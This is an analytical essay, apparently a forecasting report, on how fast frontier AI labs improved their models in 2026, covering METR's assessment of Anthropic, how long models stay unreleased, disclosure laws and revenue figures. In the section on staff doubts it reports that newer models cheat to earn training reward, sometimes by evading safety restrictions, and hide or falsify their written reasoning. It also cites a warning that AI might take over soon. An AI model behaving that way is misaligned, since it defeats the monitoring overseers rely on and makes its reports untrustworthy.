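Staff give much higher numbers. In informal Slack polls in October, they reported being about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what they reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally faster. For example, an engineer who writes code 12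 times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

METR (2026) had made similar objections in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that drew on a staff survey. It found that the survey was weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and how Anthropic framed the questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research long before it could replace researchers.

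### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence on the pace of research inside AI companies is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes their description of what they had access to, which included test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, the history of algorithmic improvements, staff numbers, the company's spending on its own AI agents, and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

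METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Most of the people on the project shared this judgement, but some disagreed.

The main public evidence for such a speedup comes from the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

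Almost none of this is visible from outside. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looks only at released models can see a single step up at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The change becomes clear only when the graph includes Anthropic's unreleased models. The Indian Express lists three of these, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5, and according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR got a higher figure because it included newer models. A few recent scores therefore noticeably affect the estimate, which could change again with the next model.

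METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed most of the acceleration in October, perhaps 80%, to AI, but stressed that this share was very uncertain and that other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. Staff said AI sped up progress mainly by helping people rather than by working alone, though METR saw signs that independent AI work would soon matter more.

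The assessors also looked for anything that might stop the acceleration within 12 months, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments, and found nothing significant. They weren't confident in this result, because their understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times as Anthropic gave them more detail.

### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to put it together. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement much more than METR would like. The missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to estimate r or judge how soon computing power will run short.

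In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make them harder to check. He said publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. This concern is reasonable, but withholding the causes will leave the public least informed about the most important improvements.

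METR is somewhat independent of the company. It runs on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies give it free access to their models. Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that the team's expectations biased the finding.

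The index used, the AECI, is a more serious problem than METR's independence. METR said it might have overestimated the acceleration because the AECI concentrates on tasks with easily checked answers, other changes at Anthropic may have contributed, and the company's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR could also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had recently risen again and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

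The AECI also differs from the Epoch Capabilities Index, though Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not get a clear explanation of how. His best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and more multi-step tasks that a model does alone, while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch AI's. He watches Anthropic's index more closely because those skills matter more for a feedback loop. Because it emphasises those skills, it may exaggerate progress towards an AI that can also do other work, such as closing a company's books.

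A company's public statements can lag well behind its internal evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR also compared the public version of the August risk report with a private one and, as KSL reports, said that the public version "overall understates" how much research was accelerating. Anyone who relied on the public version would have underestimated that acceleration.

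Outsiders have other measurements, but they are limited. In late November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) assessed the research skills of public models for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and found that these skills were becoming harder to measure as they improved. Testing public models also can't show how good the unreleased ones are. According to thezvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI took a more useful step that month by publishing how the perplexity of its models, a measure of how badly they predict text, had fallen over time in the first stage of training. It also called on other companies to do the same. If several companies did this regularly, outsiders could see a change of pace before the models went on sale, although perplexity doesn't show which new abilities a model has.

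### Why the acceleration may be smaller than it looks

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that AI is much worse at real research than test results suggest. He uses figures from OpenAI and Google on how often AI completes tasks set by their own staff, sorted by how long each task would take a person. AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Task-length estimates converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google.

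Part of the difference is expected, because METR measures tasks by how long a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. That leaves a factor of three or four unexplained. Naam also found that task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, so the difference was increasing.

Even a constant difference would matter for forecasts. Naam reports that the length of task AI completes 80% of the time has roughly doubled with every five-point rise in the index. At 15 points a year, it doubles every four months. A 33-fold overestimate is about five doublings, so a forecaster who used the test-based figure would predict that AI could handle real research tasks of a given length about 20 months before it actually could.

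This is good evidence against forecasts of full automation that extend the test results. It is weaker evidence against METR's estimate of current pace, because staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by helping people. A researcher who hands over dozens of 15-minute tasks a day and checks the answers could work much faster, even if AI never finished a week-long project alone. Staff may also give AI harder work as it improves, which would keep the success rate flat. Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures, so the companies may be progressing at different speeds.

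Naam's point about catching up bears more directly on METR's result. He accepts that Anthropic has accelerated but says much of the acceleration came from catching up with the leaders. A company that starts behind can copy what others have shown to work, and that kind of progress becomes harder once it is in front. A year at double speed also doesn't put Anthropic's best secret model a year ahead of every public model, because part of the gain only brought the company level with the leaders.

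Naam also summarises an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much of the gain came from AI. Their finding doesn't contradict METR's, because METR ruled out only faster growth in the computing power used for training, and companies also spend money on experiments, data and staff. Some of the extra spending may pay for running AI assistants, in which case the economists and METR could be describing the same cause in different terms.

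If Garicano and Imas are right that money drove most of the acceleration, the acceleration will probably fade when budgets stop growing so fast. If AI drove most of it, better AI could strengthen it. METR saw more of the relevant data than Garicano and Imas could have, but the public can't examine its reasons for crediting AI with 80%.

AI progress has accelerated before without a feedback loop. Epoch AI found faster progress in public models and attributed it to reasoning models, which were trained with a new method that people had invented. A similar advance inside Anthropic could raise the AECI for a year without any lasting change in how fast the company can improve its models.

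### How forecasters reacted

METR's report changed several prominent forecasts within weeks. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts two kinds of system. A "superhuman AI researcher" could take over AI research, and a "top-expert-dominating AI" could automate all white-collar work, which is close to AGI as defined here. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median date for the superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. All the group's forecasters now expect that system to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress, and they give the top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

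Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had given the acceleration that then appeared only about a 4% chance. Lifland calculates that if METR is right, AI's speedup of research is five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. Earlier in the year, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

Paul Christiano, long the leading gradualist, said in an interview after the report that very rapid progress was likely very soon, that AI might take over within six to 12 months, and that developers should pause until they had better safety measures, according to thezvi's account. This is consistent with his earlier argument, since a feedback loop could be very fast and still be smooth for the people inside the laboratory.

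Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher is slightly less likely than not to arrive in 2027. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. He also thinks some people are overreacting, and that much of what METR found was already clear from what Anthropic and OpenAI had said about themselves.

These revised forecasts aren't independent evidence of a faster pace. The AI Futures Project names METR's report as the biggest influence on its new dates, and that report depended on data from one company. A forecaster who raises their estimate of the internal pace because of METR's report, then raises it again because several experts have shortened their timelines, counts the same observations twice.

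The new dates affect the chance of a sudden reveal, because the sooner AGI comes, the more of the remaining progress has to appear at the reveal, unless companies release their faster progress as they make it. If a laboratory worked at twice the public rate and released a model every two months, each release would show customers as much progress as the public trend produces in four months, and everybody would notice the acceleration.

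### A range for internal pace

The gap formula uses the internal pace as a multiple of the public trend, but METR compared Anthropic's pace with its own past pace. These multiples are equal only if Anthropic used to improve as fast as the public frontier. If it had been improving at 80% of that rate, METR's 1.9 would mean a pace of about 1.5 times the public trend.

A pace of 1.3 to 2.5 is defensible for the most advanced laboratories in late 2026, with 1.7 as a central estimate. That estimate is a little below METR's because of Anthropic's slow start and the index's focus on tasks that are easy to check. A pace below 1.3 would mean METR had misread most of the private evidence it saw, and one above 2.5 would mean a large part of recent progress was missing from the index. The range is a judgement rather than a calculation from data, and it relies heavily on evidence about Anthropic because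 no outside group has published a comparable assessment of OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

The range should be checked before it is applied far into 2027. Davidson and Houlden estimate that progress is likely to run at three or more times the trend if AI comes to do all of the research, although a shortage of computing power could still slow it. A laboratory that kept its newest model to itself for six months would make about ten months of trend progress at the central pace, and 18 months at three times the trend. Eighteen months of trend progress is about 22 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where GPT-5 is 24 points above GPT-4.

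## How long laboratories keep models unreleased

If a laboratory's internal progress runs at 1.7 times the public trend, each month it delays releasing a model widens the gap between its internal models and its products by 1.7 months of progress at the public rate. The length of the delay depends on company policy, so past delays help predict future ones only while the reasons for them still hold.

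### The dates in a model's life

After a model finishes training, its developer's staff typically start using it, then the company announces it, gives selected outsiders restricted access, and finally opens general access to anyone willing to pay. The order varies, and some models never reach general access. Either restricted or general access can count as the end of the release lag. Companies seldom publish the date of first internal use, so for most models outsiders can calculate only a minimum lag, counted from the first public evidence that the model existed.

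| Model | In use by staff | Announced | Restricted access | General access | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full size | By 14 February 2019 | 14 February 2019 | Smaller versions first | 5 November 2019 | At least 264 days, general |
| GPT-4 | About August 2022, when training ended | 14 March 2023 | 7 February 2023, inside Bing | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months, general |
| o3 | By 20 December 2024 | 20 December 2024 | 2 February 2025, inside another product | 16 April 2025 | At least 117 days, general |
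| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | None; similar model on 9 June 2026 | 42 days, restricted; 105 days to the similar model |
| GPT-6 Astra | By 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | Within days of launch | At least 27 days, restricted |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | By September 2026 | September 2026 | None | None by 24 November 2026 | At least 55 days so far |

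For Astra, the count starts when Reuters reported OpenAI's warning that the unreleased model might have critical hacking abilities, though staff had presumably used it for some time by then. The dates for o3 come from Epoch AI, but the version OpenAI sold in April differed from the one it had shown in December.

GPT-4 went unreleased for seven months, and Field and colleagues recall that six of those months were spent on safety research and revision. At the time, the public frontier was rising by about 8 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about 5 points in seven months. At today's rate it rises that much in only four months, so a seven-month wait would now put a laboratory much further ahead of public models.

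Two models in the table reached customers under another name. Microsoft's Bing chatbot ran on GPT-4 for five weeks before the companies said so, and OpenAI built its "deep research" tool on a version of o3. A forecaster who tests new products may therefore spot a stronger model before its developer announces it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives the best-documented recent example. Early training results suggested that the model would be very capable. Before giving staff wide access, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems, which it had not done for any earlier model. Staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026.

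Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, 42 days after its staff got access to it. In tests, the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic offered it only to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work. The company wrote that its formal safety policy had not required this restriction.

Mythos had been secret for about a month when Fortune reported in late March that Anthropic had left a draft announcement of the model where anyone could find it online. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model.

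On 9 June Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale. That was 105 days after staff first used Mythos and 63 days after its announcement. Mythos Preview never went on general sale, so 105 days is how long ordinary customers waited for similar abilities.

Mythos also seems to have been above trend. Anthropic compared how fast its models' scores on its own index, the AECI, rose before and after each of the three previous models. Scores rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast afterward, depending on which model marked the breakpoint. The error bars on Mythos's score are large because few of the tests were hard enough to measure it precisely.

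Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human research. The people involved told the company in interviews that the older models available at the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic admitted that this was the evidence it could disclose least about, because the details would help competitors. It also reported that several early claims of major research contributions by Mythos turned out to be overstated when examined. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

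If Anthropic is right, Mythos combined a modest capability jump with a short wait. At 1.7 times the trend rate, the 42 days add a little over two months of trend progress, and the 105 days add about six. The public frontier also advanced during the wait. By Epoch AI's scores, GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April, is about 1.6 points above the best earlier OpenAI model, which reduces the six months by more than one. A wait this long could produce a sudden reveal only with a much larger jump or a much faster pace.

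### Why the longest waits are missing

Outsiders can't measure how long a developer has kept a model unreleased if the developer has never mentioned it. Among known models, those with the longest waits are the most likely to still be unreleased, and the average leaves out models until they are released.

Suppose a laboratory finishes a model every two months and alternately releases one after two months and holds the next for twelve. A year after it finished the first, outsiders have seen three releases, each with a lag of two months. The true average is seven months, but outsiders can't tell that from these releases. The minimum wait for OpenAI's mathematics model therefore belongs in the table. Leaving it out because it has no release date would bias the figures towards short waits.

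An opposite bias makes the usual delay look longer than it is, because companies tend to publish detailed dates for the models that worry them, which they hold back longer than usual. Anthropic recorded the start of Mythos's internal use partly because the safety review that preceded it was new. An ordinary update may go from staff to customers within weeks, and nobody writes down when staff first used it.

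The gap at reveal also depends on how many models a company withholds in a row, because the new system is compared with the last one outsiders could use. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but delayed it to meet its safety criteria. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026), OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use on 17 November. By then, its customers had gone 75 days without a new flagship since the first Astra. If OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.2 too, the gap would have kept growing, even if no single model had been held back unusually long.

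### Mathematics from models that nobody can buy

Companies sometimes publish the work of a model they aren't ready to sell. In September 2026 OpenAI said an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Later that month the company said an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

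On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts generated by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive chatbot service. If each family answered one problem, the model produced something worth publishing on about 9% of the problems. OpenAI gave no release date for the model.

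Mathematicians have checked these results unevenly. Many come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that an independent group of mathematicians had advised on the release but not endorsed the findings. OpenAI also withheld the model's name and the prompts behind the results, so nobody outside the company could repeat the work.

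The Riemann hypothesis is a much better verified case. It concerns the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed, and mathematicians had tried to prove it since 1859. Anthropic's mathematician Levent Alpöge says he and Claude found a proof on the night of 15 November. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean code on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's stock market debut.

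A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained a precise statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and several separately written programs checked the proof. Two of those programs come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

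According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland found that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. The code also proves a broader version of the Riemann hypothesis for a family called Dirichlet L-functions, though not the most general form. On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, so the delay is weak evidence about whether the proof is correct.

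The proof is much easier to verify than Claude's part in it. Alpöge chose the approach and wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*. His announcement did not name the version of Claude, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, but later reports call it an unreleased research version. Nobody has published how much computing power Claude used, or whether a commercially available model could have done the same with an equally expert partner.

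The result surprised people who knew the field. A month earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that people and AI might manage a proof by 2050, and some forecasters had expected one around 2035, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. There had been a partial warning earlier in 2026, when Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had found a new related result, which passed a Lean check.

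These proofs are good evidence that both companies had unreleased models capable of remarkable mathematics by the autumn, but weak evidence of a large general lead, because mathematics is unusually easy to train for. The two companies produced these results within about two months of each other, so neither seems to have been alone at the frontier, even though the public had access to neither model.

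### Staff who doubt that some models can be released

Safety concerns may now keep some models in the laboratory for much longer. In a 24 November report for the news site Axios, Mills found that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Her sources called these models far more powerful than anything on sale, though the models did not yet far surpass people in virtually every field.

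The sources said that developers train models by rewarding success on tests, and that more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, sometimes by evading safety restrictions. Researchers had relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch this, but the sources said the newest models show less of their reasoning or give a false account of it. Some insiders thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models.

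OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so had downsides. It had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model so that it could improve security.

Neither company announced a general halt or stopped selling new models. Exame notes that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra a week before the Axios report and began offering a version of the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol in ChatGPT on 23 November. These were separate from the models that worried staff. The day before, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a limit on the most powerful systems until developers could control them reliably, but his proposal was not binding.

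People alarmed about safety are probably more willing to talk to a reporter, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. But the companies' replies confirm the main point, that safety problems are already causing delays. Mills also describes a compromise some insiders favour, in which companies keep their best models private and sell products built on them for science, business and other fields. Customers would then see narrow products improve steadily but know little about the general system behind them.

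### Reasons to hold back and reasons to sell

Field and colleagues interviewed their 25 AI researchers before any of the 2026 delays, and 17 expected more advanced systems to stay internal. Twenty of them gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on governments.

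The interviewees raised these reasons, with the number of interviews in which each came up:

| To keep the model internal | Interviews | To release it | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitors could use it to catch up | 12 | The company needs revenue and investors | 10 |
| Research needs the computing power | 10 | Governments may intervene against secrecy | 7 |
| Others could copy or misuse it | 6 | The company's business or culture favours openness | 6 |
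| | | Outside experts can find more valuable uses | 4 |
| | | Secrets get out anyway | 3 |

The counts show which arguments are common among researchers, but they don't measure how strongly each argument will influence a company. One author sorted the arguments alone, and Claude helped classify the interviewees' positions.

The argument from computing power is the most specific to AI. A chip can't serve customers and run research at the same time. One researcher gave the example of $100,000 of computing that might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries. At that ratio, a company would have to charge customers ten times its computing costs to earn as much as it would save by using the chips for research. The argument weakens if research is limited by something else, such as good experiments, because extra AI researchers would then be worth less.

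A startup founder countered that laboratories need to raise another $20 billion every year and must show growing revenue to do so. This argument applies somewhat less to Anthropic, whose stock market debut raised $81 billion, according to the Associated Press. That would cover several years at the founder's figure, though shareholders will expect growth.

A company can also make money from its best model without releasing it. Another interviewee expected companies to train a large model, keep it, and use it to teach smaller, cheaper ones that they would sell. This would stop competitors from training their own systems on the large model's answers. The need for revenue is therefore a reason to expect products, but a weaker reason to expect the best model to be among them.

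So far, the documented delays fit the argument about misuse, though only six interviewees raised it. Anthropic restricted Mythos because of its hacking capabilities, then sold a model of the same class two months later. But a company that kept a model unreleased to gain an advantage over its competitors would have little reason to say so.

### A company that planned to skip products

Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, came closest to planning a sudden reveal. It announced that its only goal and product would be a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Sutskever told Bloomberg that the company would do nothing else until it had built one.

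He later softened this plan. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said the plan might change if development took a long time, and that there was value in letting the world see powerful AI. Even if the company went straight for superintelligence, he expected to release it gradually.

Under its original plan, Safe Superintelligence would have released no commercial precursors, though its competitors still would have. It could surprise the public only by overtaking OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all had far more money for computing power, so it would need a much better method. A forecaster who worries about this company is therefore mainly predicting a jump in capability.

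OpenAI has long argued for gradual release. In "Planning for AGI and beyond" (2023), it wrote that releasing successively stronger products would give people and institutions time to adapt. But it also said it might change course if the risks of releasing a model came to outweigh the benefits. Many of the employees in the Axios report think some models have reached that point. OpenAI's policy suggests it wants customers to see the steps towards AGI, but the company never promised to release every model.

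### Rivals and open-weight models

Public models can keep improving even when a company withholds its best one. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so no company can later withdraw them. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months, or 8 points on its index, behind the best closed models.

The lag in months and the gap in points seem to disagree because they measure different things. The open-weight model Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. A closed model, Gemini 3 Pro, had already passed that level on 18 November 2025, which puts Kimi K2.6 five months behind. By April, though, the best closed models were six to eight points ahead, and eight points of progress would take more than six months at 15 points a year. The gap in points matters more for a sudden reveal, since the public would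 compare the new system with the best one it could then use.

If every leading company stopped selling new models tomorrow, open-weight developers would presumably match today's best products within several months. The public would keep seeing progress, and nobody could hide an ordinary lead for long. However, Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed models on sale, so the open-weight models were further behind the ones that staff at the closed companies were using. The lag might also grow after the releases stopped, because developers who train on the answers of better models would have nothing new to learn from.

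Rivals with closed models put a tighter limit on how long a laboratory can keep a model unreleased, because they are closer to the frontier, but only if they sell what they have. If OpenAI withheld a model to gain an advantage, Anthropic could win customers by releasing an equally capable one. Competition would do little to shorten the wait if both companies withheld their models because neither could control them. The Axios report describes the same doubts at both companies, which makes a shared delay more plausible than it was when one company restricted Mythos.

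### What developers must disclose

Three sets of rules might tell governments about internal models, though much less reaches the public.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a general plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. They must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The summaries aren't public, and a company must publish a report on a particular model only when it offers that model to outsiders.

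A quarterly report could easily have missed the 42 days when staff had Mythos and the public didn't know about it. If reports are 91 days apart, the chance that one falls within a period of that length is 46%. California's computing threshold may also exclude a highly capable model. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is below the threshold.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Because its deadlines concern incidents, a company whose internal model caused none would have little to report under them, however capable the model was.

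The European Union's AI Act could give the earliest warning. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has used, or will use, more than 10²⁵ calculations in training. That is about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, so every leading model should exceed it, often long before training ends. But the Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used only for research and development before release. It's unclear how much the Act requires of a company that never intends to sell its model.

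California or EU officials may therefore learn of a powerful model before the public does, but none of these rules requires a company to announce that it has built AGI.

### What lag to assume

Four months is a reasonable central estimate of the time from first internal use to general access for a leading model in late 2026, close to the waits for o3 and the Mythos class. A reasonable range is two months, for ordinary updates, to nine months, for waits like GPT-2's. Restricted access usually comes sooner, after perhaps one to three months. These estimates are judgements from a handful of cases, and long waits are missing from them, so the upper end is probably too low.

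At the central pace of 1.7, a four-month wait produces a lead of about seven months of trend, before subtracting whatever rivals release in the meantime. A nine-month wait at a pace of 2.5 would produce a lead of 22 months, more than the 19 months of trend between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Most of that lead would come from the company's decision to wait, which requires no breakthrough.

The range applies only to models that companies intend to sell. If a laboratory decides to keep its best models private permanently, the gap grows until the company reveals what it has, someone leaks it, or a rival releases an equally good model. The debate Mills describes makes this more than a theoretical possibility. Forecasts should give it its own probability, because adding a few months to the average lag would hide how different the outcome could be.

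## What revenue, adoption and market prices can show

Outsiders can't see what a laboratory's unreleased models do, but they can see how customers use the models on sale. If those products are close to AGI, companies should be giving them large parts of their office work and paying heavily for it. Commercial figures help check estimates of D, the distance between the best product and AGI, measured in months of progress on trend. Most of these figures arrive late, some much later than others.

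### From a release to the employment figures

Suppose a developer releases an assistant that can close a company's books. An accountant can try it that afternoon. Before her firm relies on it, somebody has to connect it to the accounting software, find out what mistakes it makes and decide who signs off on its work. The firm might not cut a bookkeeping job until the bookkeeper retires.

| Step | What delays it | Where it would show up |
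|---|---|---|
| Access | The developer's decision to release | Product announcements and price lists |
| Trial | Security approval; staff who don't know the product exists | Downloads and user counts |
| Integration | Connecting data, checking errors, reorganising work | Surveys of how firms use AI |
| Revenue | Budgets, contracts, falling prices | AI companies' accounts |
| Output | Slow steps elsewhere in the firm | Productivity and GDP |
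| Employment | Notice periods, new demand, reluctance to dismiss people | Payroll data and employer surveys |

Companies may pay for AI before they integrate it into their work, for example by buying a thousand subscriptions and then working out how to use them. Revenue is therefore often the first economic figure to change.

Suppose, for illustration, that companies take three months to test a model and nine to integrate it, and official statistics take another six to appear. The statistics would then reflect the effects of a model released 18 months earlier. In that time, the best public models improve nearly as much as they did from GPT-4 to GPT-5. If real delays are similar, today's employment figures are a poor guide to today's products.

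### What the AI companies earn

AI companies usually publicize their annualized revenue, which projects a short period of sales over a whole year. OpenAI's rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI revenue tops $20 billion as computing capacity triples*. Anthropic's started lower but grew faster, from $4 billion in July 2025 to more than $9 billion by January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* (2026).

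| Annualized revenue | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $21.4 billion | About $9 billion |
| Summer 2026 | $40 billion (August) | $65 billion (end of July) |
| End of September 2026 | About $50 billion | About $71 billion |
| Newest figure | $50 billion (end of November) | $81 billion (end of October) |

OpenAI's figure for the end of 2025 comes from The News International's *OpenAI annualized revenue hits $25 billion milestone amid global adoption surge*. Both summer figures come from Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). Anthropic's two autumn figures are in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. The newest OpenAI figure comes from unnamed people quoted in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

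Even investors have misread these numbers. In late September, news reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion, which was about 40% too high. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) explains that investors had taken August's $40 billion and added the 70% growth that OpenAI later told them about. A source quoted in Hurriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) said instead that the higher number included gross revenue from partnerships so that investors could compare OpenAI with Anthropic.

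Anthropic's figures are easier to check. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), the company multiplies usage fees from the past 28 days by 13, then adds monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12. If a customer runs one expensive project during those four weeks, the total counts it 13 times. But Anthropic also had to report its actual revenue before its stock market debut. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Four quarters at $17 billion would make $68 billion, close to the annualized figures for July and September.

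Not all of this money came from people using AI in their work. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). These customers probably include other AI developers who train their own models on Claude's answers.

### Why revenue and capability can part ways

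Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and by 47% in the third. But METR, in an assessment made partly during the third quarter, judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Someone who followed only the company's sales would have thought that improvement was slowing down.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to customers who disliked several of Anthropic's models and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Customers compare each model with its rivals, so a company can improve quickly and still lose business to one that improves faster. Prices matter too. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's third-quarter revenue growth.

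In an even clearer case, OpenAI's flat autumn revenue was good evidence about the products it was selling but no evidence about a model it had not put on sale. Annualized revenue stayed near $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November, almost 20% below the company's own outlook. Hindustan Times' sources blamed the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2. In those two months, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from the model that was not for sale.

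Total revenue across companies is a better guide to what products can do than one company's revenue, because a customer who moves from Claude to ChatGPT doesn't change the total much. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue roughly quadrupled, from about $30 billion at the end of 2025 to about $121 billion nine months later. The sum is rough because the two companies count revenue differently, but the growth would still be unusually fast after any plausible correction.

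### Revenue as a forecasting anchor

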